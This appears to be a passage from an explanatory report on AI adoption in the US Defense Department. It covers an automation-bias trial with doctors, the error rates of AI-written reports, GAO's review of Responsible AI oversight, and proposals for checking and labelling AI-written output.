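A trial with doctors suggests that people often miss errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), describes how 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

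The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its output critically. The department's workshops are much shorter. The doctors' training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and the training didn't fully protect them.

People checking a weekly report might be expected to do better than the doctors, who had to reason their way to an answer. They can compare the report with the notes, and the person who wrote the notes also remembers the week. A commander who receives the finished report has neither advantage and is in a worse position than the doctors, who had the whole case in front of them.

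The trial was small, and a diagnosis differs from an office summary in many ways. Nicholas Clark, a statistician, had raised the same worry about military work in *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025), some months before the ship case. He had served as an intelligence officer with special operations units, so he knew the kind of office where the false report later began. His article is a commentary that draws on this experience and contains no measurements.

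The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Even a low error rate can lead to a false line over many reports. If an agent gets one line in a hundred wrong and each weekly report has five lines, the chance of a false line in any one report is about 5 percent. Over 50 reports, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, if the errors are independent. People could also check less as models improve, because someone who has found nothing wrong in 30 reports has little motivation to read the next one closely.

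The error rate of the reports people wrote by hand is still missing. Staff forget things, exaggerate and copy last week's text. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than they did, an office would be right to use it even though some of its reports are wrong. The department could check this by comparing a few hundred old and new reports with the records behind them, which would also test the claims about reports to Congress.

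### The Government Accountability Office's review

On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the department's safeguards for AI. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach goes back to a set of ethical principles from 2020. A memo in May 2021 added six broad aims, or tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. By April 2026, 29 were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

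GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the five military services, three agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the results:

| Subject of the question | Answers about the ten projects |
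|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Bodies to oversee the work | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

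The three "don't know" answers are the most worrying. A system can work well in tests and then get worse when its data or users change, and without monitoring nobody may notice. The answer about risks is harder to interpret, because the six offices that had found some may have looked harder than the other four.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) includes two qualifications from Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. She notes that some of the projects were at an early stage, and that the tenets come from a memo, so they aren't binding in the way a department instruction is.

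Ten projects are also a small share of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher. GAO warns that its sample can't represent the rest. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and ended almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it couldn't have covered the agents staff later built there. Special Operations Command took part, but its answers concerned one project and came well before the ship incident.

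GAO's findings about the central offices don't depend on the sample, and they are more serious. The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to share problems and solutions, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

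A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, in the division that looks after Responsible AI. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and officials didn't expect to fill the others during a reorganisation. Three people are too few to examine the whole department's work, though they can write guidance and answer questions.

In August 2025 the reorganisation also moved the CDAO, which contains the division, from the deputy secretary to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He is now responsible both for spreading AI through the department and for the main office that oversees its responsible use. This could work well if it brings the safeguards in early. The two aims were never completely separate, since the division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust. But when they conflict, Michael decides, and he has been promising reports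 in five hours.

A Marine Corps respondent quoted in the review also said that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks. An Air Force respondent complained that companies revealed too little about the data and workings of their models. If the chatbot in the ship case ran on a classified network, an analyst using it would have had less help in testing an answer and little information about how the model produced it.

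GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which were still open in May. The department agreed to both new recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department hadn't acted on them by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The department may not fix the staff shortage, because officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to hire anyone. It didn't answer when NPR asked about its timetable.

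In his January speech at SpaceX, Pete Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That may be true of a race to build better weapons, but it is less persuasive for reports, because a check can take a minute and a commander gains nothing from receiving a false report sooner.

### Training and review rules for GenAI.mil users

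The rules for using GenAI.mil specify which kinds of information users may enter, but only remind them in general terms to double-check the output.

Hegseth ordered personnel to start using the site immediately, without waiting for them to take the department's free training. Workshop instructors have told users they are responsible for the result, and the department's ethical principles also make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement, Schuler notes.

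All of this requires users to check AI output but doesn't specify how. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying information from AI, and the department doesn't appear to have adopted one by early December.

Most of what staff write on GenAI.mil is harmless, and a uniform procedure that made them document a check on every email would use up the time they had saved. People also tend to tick the box without reading when they find a rule pointless. It would make more sense to match the check to the consequences of an error. Whoever writes a weekly report could compare it with the notes, and a second person could do the same for anything that might lead to a military operation or go to Congress.

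Labeling AI-written reports would take even less work. The officials who stopped the boarding learned only when they investigated that the analyst had used a chatbot. With a label, the people who received the report could have asked about it much earlier. But a label alone loses its value once most documents carry one, which is likely under an order to use AI every day. It would be more useful to follow each claim with a reference to the note or document behind it, so that readers can check the claim. The software can add these references, but it can get them wrong, so someone still has to open a few.
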